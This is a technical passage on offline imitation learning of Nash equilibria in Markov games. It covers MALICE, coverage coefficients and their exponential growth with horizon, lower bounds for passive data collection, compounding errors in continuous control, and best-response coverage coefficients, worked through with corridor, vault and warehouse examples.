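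The worst case occurs in the gate game, where an intruder who deviates is at the gate almost all the time, but only about βN of the N recorded states show the guard there. Estimating an error rate near one half to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² of these gate states, so N must be on the order of 1/(βε²). If the expert always takes the same action in each state and the true error is about ε, the variance is smaller, at most about ε/β. The number of recorded states needed to tell an error of ε from one of 2ε is then on the order of 1/(βε), which still includes the factor 1/β.

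The calculation also assumes the weights are known. A simulator can provide as many runs as needed to estimate the numerator d^{π,φ_i}(s), but the denominator d^{π_E}(s) has to be estimated from the demonstrations. Among 10,000 recorded states, one with probability 0.01 appears about 100 times, give or take 10, so its weight is uncertain by about 10%.

Plain cloning needs a similar number of demonstrations to reach a small weighted error. With n recordings of a state and A possible joint actions, the recorded action frequencies are on average within ½√(A/n) of the expert's. The rarest states have about βN recordings, so

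N = A/(4βε²)

recorded states bring the average error in each state down to ε, and a logarithmic factor more makes this hold in all states at once. A clone with error at most ε in every state has a MALICE error of at most ε for every deviation, even though nobody has run a simulator or computed a weight.

Using the same data more cleverly cannot, in general, remove the need for a large dataset either. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* proves that any method without access to the expert needs on the order of C_max/α² recorded samples to guarantee a Nash gap of order α. C_max is the largest density ratio that a player can cause by best-responding to some policy of the other. The proof uses two games with the same transitions but slightly different rewards in one state, where the players must randomise. The equilibrium probabilities in that state differ by an amount proportional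 to α, so telling the games apart takes on the order of 1/α² recordings of play there. If the state makes up only a fraction p of the data at its step, C_max is 1/p and the dataset must be 1/p times as large to contain that many recordings.

This lower bound also applies to MALICE. A learner can use the simulator to find out that a deviation leads to the rare state, but not which equilibrium the expert plays there, because the two games have the same transitions. MALICE removes 1/β from the formula that links its training error to regret, but it still needs enough demonstrations of rare states that a deviator can make common.

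### The number of deviations

MALICE also requires a lot of computation. It goes through all deviations in every round, and *Learning Equilibria from Data* points out that their number grows exponentially with the number of states. A deviation assigns one of the agent's k actions to each combination of a state and a recommended action, so there are k^{k|S|} deviations. An agent with three actions in a game with ten states has 3³⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, deviations. At a million simulated deviations per second, one round would take six and a half years.

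Tang and colleagues call MALICE efficient because it reduces the problem to a standard one in online convex optimisation. Efficiency in this sense excludes the time needed to evaluate the loss. They leave practical approximations to future work.

The exponential running time comes from the loop in the published algorithm, not from the loss itself, because there is a faster way to find the worst deviation. If the other agents are held to the current policy and the deviator's reward in each state is the learner's estimated error there, finding the deviation with the largest weighted error is an ordinary single-agent planning problem. Dynamic programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps. The solution may be a deviation that changes over time, which Tang and colleagues don't allow, but including such deviations only makes the loss stricter. Freihaut and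 colleagues use a similar idea in an algorithm for experts who can be queried.

A designer could also shorten the loop by listing only plausible deviations, such as a driver who always takes the motorway. The guarantee would then cover only the deviations on the list, and a driver who found a more profitable deviation outside it could still exploit the learner.

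## How the cost of weak coverage grows exponentially with the horizon

A deviator can make a rare state common, and the bound of order εuH/β weights an error there by up to 1/β. Tang and colleagues state, without deriving it, that 1/β can grow exponentially with the horizon. A long corridor shows how this happens.

### A corridor with a vault at the end

An intruder walks down a corridor of H doors, with a vault behind the last one. At each door, it either goes through or leaves for the rest of the episode. In the vault, a guard must fasten one of two locks. If the guard picks the wrong one, the intruder earns 1 and the guard loses 1. Every other decision is worth 0 to both. The expert guard always picks the right lock, and the expert intruder goes through each door with probability ½. This is a Nash equilibrium, because against this guard the intruder earns 0 whatever it does.

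The expert intruder reaches the vault only by going through all H doors, which has probability

½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2^(−H).

A deviator who goes through every door always reaches the vault, so the density ratio there is 2^H, or about 1.07 billion for H = 30. An episode has H + 1 steps, counting the decision in the vault, so the vault's probability averaged over those steps is β = 2^(−H)/(H + 1), or 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for 30 doors.

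The probability that all N demonstrations miss the vault is (1 − 2^(−H))^N, so it takes about 3 × 2^H demonstrations to have a 0.95 probability of seeing the vault at least once. The guarantee for cloning is informative only if the cloning error ε is below β/(2u). Here u = 1, because the penalty for one wrong lock is 1.

| Doors | Density ratio at the vault | Demonstrations to see the vault once (95%) | Cloning error must be below |
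|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,066 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At a million episodes a day, recording enough data would take almost nine years for 30 doors and about nine thousand years for 40. With 30 doors, the guarantee is empty if the learner differs from the expert on more than one step in 67 billion.

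### Is the exponential real?

A bound can be much larger than the loss it limits, so the table alone doesn't prove that the learner's loss is large. Suppose the learner's intruder copies the expert, but its guard picks the wrong lock with probability p. The cloning error is then ε = pβ. A deviator who goes through every door gains p(1 − 2^(−H)), which is almost exactly ε/β. The bound is 4(H + 1)ε/β, or 124 times ε/β for 30 doors. It exceeds the actual loss by a factor of about 4(H + 1), which grows only linearly with H, so the exponential factor 1/β is part of the actual loss.

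A better algorithm can't avoid this problem, for the same reason as in the pair of warehouses. A million demonstrations of the 30-door corridor miss the vault with probability 0.999. If they miss it, they don't show which lock is right, so in one of the two possible cases the learner's guard picks the wrong lock at least half the time. In that case, the deviator gains at least 0.499 on average over datasets.

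The exponential growth is an artefact, however, when nothing in the rare state depends on the learner. If the vault had only one lock, β would be the same, but every guard would be perfect. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) makes a similar objection to the all-policy concentrability coefficient. A few policies that nobody would want to use can make the coefficient exponentially large, even if it is small for all the good policies.

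The growth rate also depends on the expert. If the expert intruder goes through each door with probability 0.9 instead of ½, the ratio after 30 doors is 0.9^(−30), or about 24. With probability 0.1, it is 10³⁰. Both ratios grow exponentially with the number of doors, but at 30 doors only the second is too large to be workable.

### Products of action probabilities

The corridor is an example of a general rule. The probability of a path is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. When a different policy π follows the same path, the transition probabilities are unchanged and cancel from the ratio. The density ratio at step h is therefore

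d_h^π(s) / d_h^{π_E}(s) = E[ Π_{k<h} π(a_k | s_k) / π_E(a_k | s_k) ],

where the average is over the expert's own paths that arrive in s at step h. (The formula assumes that the expert sometimes takes every action that π takes.) If the expert gives every action a probability of at least p, the ratio is at most p^(−(h−1)). The corridor reaches this limit because only one path leads to the vault.

The growth can be exponential even when no decision ends the episode. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, describe a row of n states with the goal at the right end. Each state has two actions that move one place left and one that moves one place right. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random takes 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to get from the left end to the goal. For n = 50 that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps, while a policy that always moves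 right needs 49.

The formula above is the sum of the average times that the n − 1 advances take. At the left end, a left move changes nothing, so the first advance takes 3 steps on average. For each later state, let e be the average time to advance from it and e′ the average time to advance from the state before it. With probability ⅔ the walker slips back and must make two advances, so e = 1 + ⅔(e′ + e), which gives e = 3 + 2e′. The times are therefore 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on. Every wrong move in this example takes only a few steps to undo, so small u doesn't protect against small β.

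Kakade and Langford use the example against policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy using only the states that policy visits. Until the walker reaches the goal, such a method has no information about which direction is better. They add that reweighting data from another policy can't fix this, because if that policy reached the goal in a reasonable time, the weights would have to be exponentially large.

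### Lower bounds for passively collected data

The corridor's expert was chosen in advance, and a different one might have covered the vault. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, ask how well the best possible choice can do. Someone picks a data-collecting policy without knowing the environment, records episodes that include rewards, and hands them to a learner that must find a policy within ε of the optimum. Xiao and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of

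A^min(|S|−1, H) / ε²

episodes, where A is the number of actions.

The proof uses a "combination lock", a corridor in which each door has one correct action and every other action leads to a dead end. For any data-collecting policy, there is a lock whose correct action in each state is the one the policy takes least often. With A actions available, the policy takes the correct one with probability at most 1/A, so it passes k doors with probability at most A^(−k). The only reward comes after the last door, and its mean is positive in one version of the lock and negative in the other. A good learner should open the lock only in the first version, but it can tell the two versions apart only from episodes that reach the end.

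In the worst case, no data-collecting policy does better than picking actions uniformly at random, because favouring some actions makes the least likely ones rarer. Starting from a good policy doesn't help, since the bound holds even when the data-collecting policy is within 2ε of the optimum. For long-run average reward over an endless episode, no finite number of episodes is enough, because even a state that takes extremely long to reach can matter.

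A learner that chooses its own actions during data collection can open the lock quickly. It tries the actions at the first door until one works, then moves to the next. With 4 actions and 30 doors, this takes at most 120 attempts, compared with 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, if it acts randomly. Exponential growth is also avoided if the data collector can place the system in any state and try any action there, since the number of samples needed is then polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

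Xiao and colleagues also give an upper bound, based on the claim that under uniformly random data, the density ratio of any state-action pair after t steps is at most A^min(t+1, |S|). The limit A^(t+1) follows from the product rule, but the limit A^|S| is wrong in general. The proof treats the uniform policy as a random draw from all fixed deterministic policies, but the two differ when an episode returns to a state, because a fixed policy must repeat its earlier action there. For example, suppose there are two states and two actions, and in the starting state one action stays while the other leaves permanently. A policy that always stays has a ratio of 2^(t+1) after t steps, which exceeds the claimed limit of 4 when t > 1. The error doesn't affect the lower bound, or the upper bound when the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

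In this two-state example, coverage is poor only at late steps. Averaged over H steps, the uniform policy spends about 2/H of its time in the first state, so the averaged ratio is only H/2. Recordings from the first few steps are enough if the expert acts the same way at every step. But if its policy changes over time, the learner also needs recordings from late steps, and the amount of data required grows exponentially with H even with only two states.

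In Xiao and colleagues' lower bound, the recordings come from a policy that usually fails to open the lock, and the learner must do better than that policy. An expert who opens the lock reveals the whole combination in one demonstration, so the bound does not apply to a single imitator's value gap. The result matters for imitation in games, where a deviator can open a lock that the expert rarely opens, and the other agents must know what to do in the states behind it.

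In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) had earlier proved an exponential gap between learning from fixed data and active learning for learners that estimate values as a linear function of given features. The gap remains even if the learner receives exact rewards and transitions instead of noisy samples, and the data distribution is the best that could be chosen in advance.

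### States that record the past

An expert who rarely leaves the corridor covers the vault well. But no expert can achieve good coverage when the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon, because β is at most 1/|S|. This happens when the right action depends on everything that came before, so the state has to include the history. After 30 choices between left and right there are 2³⁰ histories, and at least one of them has probability 2⁻³⁰ or less under any expert.

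Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a lower bound on the number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon H. Their environment is a tree in which each of A actions leads to a new branch, so there are A^H leaves after H steps. Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, except for one where the probability is ½ + ε. Under any data distribution, some leaf has probability at most A^(−H), so a policy that goes straight to that leaf has a density ratio of at least A^H. Finding the best leaf takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples.

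Unlike in the combination lock, choosing actions during data collection doesn't help here. The learner can reach any leaf, but visiting one provides no information about the others. Chen and Jiang conclude that a small concentrability coefficient is an assumption about the environment at least as much as about the data.

For the guard, the equivalent is a building where the intruder turns left or right 30 times and each route ends at a different vault. Even if the expert intruder chooses each turn at random, a million demonstrations show fewer than 0.1% of the vaults. If the right locks are unrelated to one another, the guard can only guess at the other vaults, and an intruder who heads for one of them wins half the time on average. But if the right lock depends only on the last turn, and the learner knows this, a handful of demonstrations is enough, even though β is still at most 2^(−30).

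Chen and Jiang also give a case in which a huge number of states does no harm. A robot moves through a grid and sees one of an enormous number of possible camera images, generated at random from its current cell. The probability of an image given a cell is the same under every policy, so the density ratio of an image is at most the largest density ratio of a cell. That ratio stays small if the data come from a mixture of policies, one for each cell, chosen to make that cell as likely as possible. With |Z| cells and actions chosen uniformly at random from A options, the coefficient for cell-action pairs is at most |Z|·A. For 100 cells and 4 actions, the bound is 400, whatever the number of images.

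That calculation treats images from the same cell as equivalent because they behave alike. If a learner merges states that only look alike, exponential growth can return. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that must estimate a policy's value from recordings and knows only a class of candidate value functions. When almost no state appears twice in the data, the learner can't distinguish two states to which every candidate assigns the same values, so it has to treat them as one. They construct a problem in which the ordinary density ratio is of order H³, but the ratio after merging is exponential in H. The number of recordings needed is then also exponential, even if they are complete episodes from a single policy. This result applies only to imitators that use value functions, since an imitator that copies actions doesn't have to estimate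 values.

### Ratios for states and for whole trajectories

States that don't record the past have the opposite effect. Suppose a driver chooses between two parallel roads 30 times, and the state records only the current road. If the expert chooses at random, each road has probability ½ at every step, so a deviator who always takes the left road has a state density ratio of 2. But the expert takes the left road 30 times in a row with probability only 2^(−30), so the trajectory density ratio is 2³⁰. The state ratio is much smaller because many different paths lead to the same road.

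Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that for every C ≥ 1 and every horizon H, there is a problem whose largest ratio is C for state-action pairs at a single step and C^H for trajectories. This difference matters in their setting because the learner doesn't observe rewards. Instead, a person compares two complete trajectories and says which is better.

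A two-step example shows why covering single steps is not enough for such a learner. The actions are a and b, and every recorded trajectory is either a then b or b then a. Each action appears half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio is at most 2. The reward is either 1 for every a and 0 for every b, or the reverse. Both recorded trajectories have a total reward of 1 in either case, so the learner can't tell which case it is in by comparing them. The best trajectory is a then a in the first case and b then b in the second, and any learner falls short of the best total by at least 1 in at least one case.

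Zhan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the per-step ratio is at most C, the loss can stay on the order of min(C − 1, 1) however large the dataset is. If the trajectory ratio is at most C, the loss can be on the order of √((C − 1)/N) after N comparisons, and their algorithm nearly achieves this rate for large N. With a trajectory ratio of up to 2³⁰, reducing the loss to 0.1 would take on the order of 100 billion comparisons.

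Demonstrations are more informative than comparisons here because they show the expert's action separately in each state. If the expert's choice depends only on the current road, the state ratio of 2 determines how much weak coverage hurts imitation. The trajectory ratio matters if the expert's choice depends on the whole history, because each trajectory then ends in a different state.

### Many agents acting together

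The probability of reaching a joint state can also be tiny because several agents must act together to reach it. Suppose five intruders walk down the corridor. At each door, each intruder goes through with probability ½, independently of the others, and the whole group leaves unless all five go through. They pass one door with probability 1/32 and all 30 with probability 2^(−150), or about 10⁻⁴⁵. The probability also shrinks exponentially with the number of intruders, so with enough of them it is tiny even for a single door. Chen and Zhang call the corresponding growth of joint action sets the "curse of multiagents".

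For deviations by one agent, most of this factor is an artefact of β. A lone deviator can raise only its own probability of going through each door from ½ to 1. The other four still follow the expert, so the group reaches the vault with probability only 2^(−120). The density ratio is therefore 2³⁰, as in the corridor with one intruder, instead of the 2¹⁵⁰ given by β. Even if the guard always picks the wrong lock, the deviator gains at most 2^(−120), so coverage of this vault matters only if the intruders can deviate as a group.

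The calculation depends on the intruders choosing independently. If a mediator flips one coin per door and sends all five through or all five out, the expert reaches the vault with probability 2^(−30). But the expert's recordings contain no case in which one intruder goes through a door and the others leave. If that case led to a separate state, a lone deviator could reach it immediately, and the density ratio there would be infinite.

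### When β stays large

The most direct remedy for a rare state is to start some demonstrations there. Kakade and Langford give their learner a restart distribution μ, which lets it begin practice episodes in states other than the real starting ones. For any policy, the discounted state distribution then satisfies

d(s) ≥ (1 − γ) μ(s),

which for a uniform μ makes β at least (1 − γ)/|S|. This is the discounted counterpart of the earlier bound 1/(H|S|) for a uniformly random start, and neither bound contains an exponential in the horizon.

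Their guarantee for single-agent reinforcement learning shows what this achieves. Suppose training from μ stops at a policy that no other policy improves on by more than ε, measured as the average advantage over the states visited from μ. The policy's shortfall from the optimum, measured from the real starting states and with values scaled to an average per step, is then at most

ε/(1 − γ)² · max_s d*(s)/μ(s),

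where d* is the optimal policy's state distribution from the real start. With a uniform μ, the last factor is at most |S|.

In the 30-door corridor, suppose each demonstration starts at one of the 30 doors or in the vault, chosen uniformly. The probability that a demonstration starts in the vault is 1/31. Starts at the last door add half of that to the probability of reaching the vault, starts at the door before it add a quarter, and so on, for a total of about 2/31. The density ratio for a deviator who starts at the first door and always reaches the vault falls from 1.07 billion to 15.5, and β rises from 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1/961. The expert's behaviour at each door is unchanged. However, somebody must be able to put the intruder and the guard in the vault and record what the expert guard does there.

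Coverage also stays reasonable when every state is a few decisions away from every other. In a town where any place is at most three turns from any other, an expert who takes every turn with probability at least 0.1 reaches any given place within three turns with probability at least 0.001. The same bound holds in every block of four steps, so β is at least 0.001/4, or 1/4,000, however many such blocks a trip has. The corridor fails this condition because an intruder who has left can't come back.

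Fast mixing does not guarantee good coverage. A process mixes fast if its state distribution soon stops depending on where it started, but the distribution it settles into can be extremely uneven. If Kakade and Langford's random walker keeps walking after reaching the goal, its starting point stops mattering within a few hundred steps for n = 50. In the long run, the walker spends half as much time in each state as in the one to its left, so its share of time in the last state is about 2^(−50). Starting from the left end, a walk of a million steps reaches the goal with probability less than one in a billion.

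A stronger condition does work, namely that whatever the current state and action, the next state is s with probability at least cν(s), for some constant c > 0 and some distribution ν that covers all states. Every policy then visits s with probability at least cν(s) at every step after the first. Random restarts can meet this condition. Noise that scatters the agents across the whole state space can too, but it limits how much anyone can control where they go.

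### Errors amplified by the dynamics

With continuous actions, exponential growth can also affect a single learner that nobody is trying to exploit. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems whose states and actions are vectors of real numbers, such as positions and steering angles. A learner almost never matches such actions exactly, so its total variation distance from a deterministic expert is 1 even if every action is only slightly off. Bounds based on that distance are therefore useless, and the learner's performance depends on whether its small errors grow over time.

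A one-dimensional example shows how a correction can increase a deviation. Let x be the distance from the centre of a lane and a the steering action. In one car, the next position is 0.9x + a, and the expert steers with a = −0.8x, which reduces x to 0.1x. In another car the steering works in reverse, so the next position is 0.9x − a, and the expert uses a = 0.8x. Without steering, both cars drift back to the centre. But if a learner applies the first expert's rule to the second car, the next position is 1.7x. A deviation of one millimetre then grows to 20 centimetres after ten steps and to 40 metres after twenty.

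Simchowitz and colleagues build a harder version from two-dimensional systems. The learner doesn't have enough data to tell which of two systems it is controlling, and each expert stabilises its own system but not the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but would imitate the expert poorly on the demonstrated states. Whatever compromise the learner chooses, small errors grow exponentially in one of the systems.

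Their main theorem has several conditions:

- The learner has only the expert's recordings and doesn't know the dynamics.
- The dynamics and the expert's policy are smooth and deterministic.
- Disturbances die out exponentially fast, both without control and under the expert's control.
- The learner's policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

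In some problems, the learner's error in operation is then at least exp(cH) times the smallest error any algorithm could achieve on the expert's states, for some constant c > 0. This holds for any training method that uses only the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment.

Under relaxed conditions that allow smooth policies whose randomness can depend on the state, the error either still grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional data than the error on the expert's states. If the dynamics may be unstable, no policy class can avoid exponential growth. A learner that knows the dynamics can avoid it, but it may need a great deal of computation.

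In the corridor, a deviator exploits a large mistake that the learner makes in a state the expert almost never visits. Here, the learner makes tiny mistakes in familiar states, and the system's response to its later actions enlarges them. Because there are no other agents, querying their behaviour or reweighting for their deviations would not help.

In a simulation of a stable system designed to be hard to imitate, ordinary behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better, and improved further when they executed four or eight predicted actions in a row before observing the state again. Sending no control signal, or only random noise, produced larger errors at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself.

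Wider coverage also helps here, because recordings from slightly off the usual path show the learner how the expert corrects small errors before they grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert's policy is smooth and stabilises the system, and if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently "spread", meaning that their probability density is not too concentrated. The spread condition uses density because β-coverage is impossible with infinitely many states.

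## Which states the demonstrations must cover

β-coverage requires the expert to visit every state, but an agent that deviates only goes where it can gain. Freihaut and colleagues used this difference in *Learning Equilibria from Data* (May 2025) to replace β with a coefficient that counts only the states that best responses reach.

### Counting only best responses

Their main setting is a two-player zero-sum game with discounted rewards. Player 1 follows a policy μ, player 2 follows a policy ν, and the expert pair (μ_E, ν_E) is a Nash equilibrium. Let br(ν) be the set of player 1's best responses to ν, and br(μ) the set of player 2's best responses to μ. For a cloned pair (μ̂, ν̂), the deviation coefficient is

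C(μ̂, ν̂) = max_{μ ∈ br(ν̂)} max_s d^{μ,ν_E}(s) / d^{μ_E,ν_E}(s) + max_{ν ∈ br(μ̂)} max_s d^{μ_E,ν}(s) / d^{μ_E,ν_E}(s).

In each term, one player picks a best response to the other player's clone. The ratio compares how often this best response visits a state with how often the expert's own policy does, with the real expert as the other player in both cases.

Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example also has a fenced yard, where an intruder pays a fine whatever the guard does. The expert intruder breaks into the warehouse in one episode out of ten and never enters the yard, so β is 0 and the demonstrations don't cover every one-player deviation. But entering the yard is never a best response, so it doesn't affect C. An intruder who always breaks in faces the guard ten times as often as the expert intruder does, which contributes 10 to C. The guard has no reason to deviate and contributes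 1, so C is 11.

The narrower count doesn't help in the 30-door corridor, because the vault is exactly where a deviator gains. C is still about 2³⁰ there.

### The bound for behaviour cloning

Let V(μ, ν) be player 1's expected total reward, let μ* be a best response to ν̂, and let ν* be a best response to μ̂. The two players' possible gains from switching add up to V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ̂, ν*). Since the expert pair is an equilibrium, V(μ*, ν_E) ≤ V(μ_E, ν_E) ≤ V(μ_E, ν*), and therefore

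Nash gap ≤ [V(μ*, ν̂) − V(μ*, ν_E)] + [V(μ_E, ν*) − V(μ̂, ν*)].

Each bracket changes only one player's policy, from the expert's to the clone's. With rewards between −1 and 1, the performance difference lemma bounds the first bracket by

2/(1−γ)² · E_{s∼d^{μ*,ν_E}}[ TV(ν_E(· | s), ν̂(· | s)) ].

This average is over the states reached when the deviator plays against the real expert, which is why C has ν_E in the numerator. Switching to the expert's own state distribution multiplies the average by at most the first ratio in C.

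The remaining average depends only on how much data there is. With B actions, a state that appears N(s) times has an error of order √(B/N(s)), and N(s) is about N·d(s), where d is the expert's state distribution. The average error is therefore of order

Σ_s d(s) √(B/(N d(s))) = √(B/N) · Σ_s √d(s) ≤ √(|S|B/N).

The same steps apply to the second bracket. With A for the larger number of actions, Freihaut and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

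Nash gap ≤ C(μ̂, ν̂) · 8/(1−γ)² · √( |S| A log²(2|S|/δ) / N ).

The number of demonstrations that guarantees a gap of ε therefore grows with C²/ε². (The paper's comparison table lists C instead of C².) The constants are too large for the bound to predict how much data is needed. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and C = 2, it takes 1.8 billion demonstrations to guarantee a gap of 1, when the largest possible gap is 20. The scaling is more informative. Raising C from 2 to 20 multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 100.

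*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut and colleagues, October 2025) defines C as the larger of the two ratios instead of their sum. A density ratio between two distributions is at least 1 somewhere, so the smallest possible value is 2 for the sum and 1 for the maximum. Under β-coverage, the largest possible values are 2/β and 1/β. The May paper gives limits of 1 and 1/β for its sum, but these are the limits for the maximum. The warehouse with the yard has C = 11 using the sum and 10 using the maximum. The October paper also compares states step by step and allows any distribution of recorded states in the denominator. The rest of this section uses the maximum.

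### Why covering rational deviations is not enough

C(μ̂, ν̂) depends on the clone, so nobody can know it before training. C(μ_E, ν_E), which counts best responses to the expert, would be more convenient. The May paper shows that offline learning can fail completely when this coefficient is infinite. It also states that the clone's coefficient approaches the expert's as the amount of data grows, and that cloning should work well when each expert policy is the unique best response to the other.

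The October paper contradicts this with a three-state game. Play starts in s₁ and moves to s₂ if player 2 chooses b₁ or to s₃ if player 2 chooses b₂, whatever player 1 does. Rewards in s₁ and s₂ are 0. In the version used for the paper's experiment, player 1 receives the following payoffs in s₃, and player 2 receives their negatives.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ | 0 | −12 |

The expert player 1 would choose a₁ in s₃, and player 2 would lose a reward of 1. The expert player 2 therefore goes to s₂, as does any player 2 who best-responds to the expert player 1. C(μ_E, ν_E) is 1, its smallest possible value.

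The demonstrations never show s₃, so player 1's clone picks a₁ and a₂ there with equal probability. Player 2 can go to s₃ and choose b₂, which gives player 1 an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × (−12) = −5.5 and player 2 a gain of 5.5. Freihaut and colleagues call this deviation irrational because the expert would punish it, but it is player 2's best choice against the clone.

The demonstrations must therefore cover best responses to any policy the learner might produce:

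C_max = max over all μ, ν of C(μ, ν).

Here C_max is infinite, because going to s₃ is a best response to player 1 choosing a₂. C_max still leaves out moves that are never a best response, such as entering the yard.

Freihaut and colleagues prove that every offline algorithm fails in some game of this kind, where C(μ_E, ν_E) is finite but C_max is infinite. If the players stay in copies of s₃ for the remaining H − 1 steps, the Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60, which is 1.65 for H = 100.

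The proof gives s₃ different payoffs, based on matching pennies, a game in which player 1 wins if both players make the same choice. It bounds what the players can gain once they are in s₃, not what they can gain from the start of the game. If player 1 randomises evenly in s₃, player 2 earns at most 0 there, no more than in s₂.

The argument does work with the payoffs in the table, divided by 12 so that they lie between −1 and 1. A second game, with the two rows swapped, produces the same demonstrations. If the clone picks a₁ with probability p at some step, player 2 earns (12 − 13p)/12 from b₂ in the first game and (13p − 1)/12 in the second. These add up to 11/12 for any p, so in at least one of the games the gap is at least 11/24 per step, or about 45 in total for H = 100.

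### Cloning in the three-state game

To test cloning with a finite C_max, Freihaut and colleagues need recordings of s₃, which the equilibrium never visits. They let each recording pass through s₃ with a chosen probability ρ. A single recording that does so shows the expert choosing a₁, which reduces the gap from 5.5 to 0. The expected gap after n recordings is therefore 5.5 · (1 − ρ)ⁿ.

| Probability ρ of recording s₃ | C_max in the paper | Average wait for s₃ | Expected gap after 4 recordings |
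|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 1.74 |
| 0 | ∞ | Never | 5.5 |

The value 1 in the first row excludes s₂, where the choice of action doesn't matter. The paper's curves match these predictions, but they come from simulating the waiting time over 100 runs. The test illustrates why C_max matters, but it doesn't check how the data requirement depends on ε.

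In a second experiment, less tailored to the theory, two players race across a 3 × 3 grid, and the first to reach a corner wins 1 from the other. The clone's Nash gap stayed roughly constant as the data grew. Mixing demonstrations of several equilibria, which cover more of the 72 joint positions, lowered the gap but did not remove it. The May paper had suggested such mixtures as a remedy but said they are rarely realistic.

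### What "rate optimal" leaves open

When C_max is finite, the lower bound of order C_max/ε² from the discussion of MALICE applies. The proof of this bound uses two versions of matching pennies in s₃, with one payoff raised by ε in the first and by 2ε in the second. For ε = 0.1, the equilibrium probability of each player's first action is 0.488 in the first version and 0.476 in the second. Telling these apart reliably takes several thousand recordings of s₃.

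In this proof, too, the gap is measured inside s₃. If we subtract a constant from the payoffs in s₃ so that its equilibrium value is barely above 0, the gap from s₁ becomes almost equal to the gap in s₃, and the expert's play doesn't change. The recordings can also come from ordinary play. If b₁ accidentally leads to s₃ with probability p, the expert visits s₃ with that probability, and C_max = 1/p.

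The May paper's upper bound for cloning, restated for horizon H, is on the order of H⁴|S|A·C_max²/ε². "Rate optimal" means only that both bounds contain 1/ε². Freihaut and colleagues list the best dependence on H, |S| and A as an open problem. They accept the remaining factor of C_max between the bounds because it is polynomial in C_max, but C_max itself can be exponential in the horizon. With C_max = 2³⁰, as in the corridor, C_max alone multiplies the number of recordings by about a billion in the lower bound and a billion billion in the upper bound.

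Most of that discrepancy comes from the order of the steps in the upper bound's proof, which takes out the largest density ratio before it adds up the errors. Let d be the expert's state distribution and d′ the deviator's. Adding up first gives

Σ_s d′(s) √(A/(N d(s))) ≤ √( (A/N) · Σ_s d′(s)/d(s) ) ≤ √( C_max |S| A / N ),

where the first inequality holds because the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. (States with very few recordings add only a smaller term.) Cloning therefore needs on the order of H⁴|S|A·C_max/ε² recordings, up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound in C_max as well as in ε. No offline method can improve on cloning by an exponential factor in the worst case, but a billion recordings for a 30-door corridor is still impractical.

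The 1/ε² rate applies to experts who randomise. If the expert is deterministic, its clone errs only in unrecorded states, which on average make up at most |S|/(eN) of the expert's state distribution. Their share of a deviator's state distribution is at most C_max times as large, so the number of recordings needed grows with C_max/ε instead of C_max/ε².

### Covering features instead of states

In the three-state game, the learner can't infer anything about s₃ from the states it has seen. States in real problems often resemble one another, and *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, by Viano and colleagues, uses this similarity. It describes each combination of a state and one player's action by d numbers, called its features, φ(s, a). In a linear Markov game, the probability of each next state and the expected reward are linear functions of these features. The paper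 assumes this linearity only when the other players follow the expert, a weaker assumption than in earlier work on such games.

Let v be the average feature vector that a deviator produces at some step, and let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the expert's play at that step, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The coefficient C_φ,max is the largest value of

√(vᵀ Λ⁻¹ v)

over all steps, players and best responses to policies the learner might output. It is large when a deviator's features point in a direction that the demonstrations rarely contain.

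Suppose half of the expert's play has features (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), so that Λ is ½ times the identity, ignoring the small extra term. A deviator chooses a pair with features (½, ½), which no demonstration contains. The pair's density ratio is infinite, but vᵀΛ⁻¹v = 2 × (¼ + ¼) = 1. By linearity, its probability of leading to each next state is the average of the two recorded pairs' probabilities. The deviator's next state therefore has the same distribution as the expert's, and the demonstrations cover it. If the deviator's pair had a third coordinate of its own, the demonstrations would contain no information about where it leads.

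Viano and colleagues prove that cloning then needs on the order of

H⁵ · C_φ,max² · d · B² / ε²

demonstrations, up to logarithms, where B limits the size of the unknown linear coefficients. The number of features replaces the number of states. The learner must also be able to approximate the expert with policies that turn linear scores of the features into action probabilities.

Any game with finitely many states is linear if every state-action pair has its own coordinate, so the lower bound in C_max still applies in general. Viano and colleagues say that C_φ,max reduces to C_max here, but it is the square of C_φ,max that is comparable to a density ratio. For example, if a deviator always ends up in one state-action pair that makes up 1% of the expert's play, the density ratio is 100 and C_φ,max is 10. The bound for cloning is then linear in the density ratio, like the rearranged bound above.

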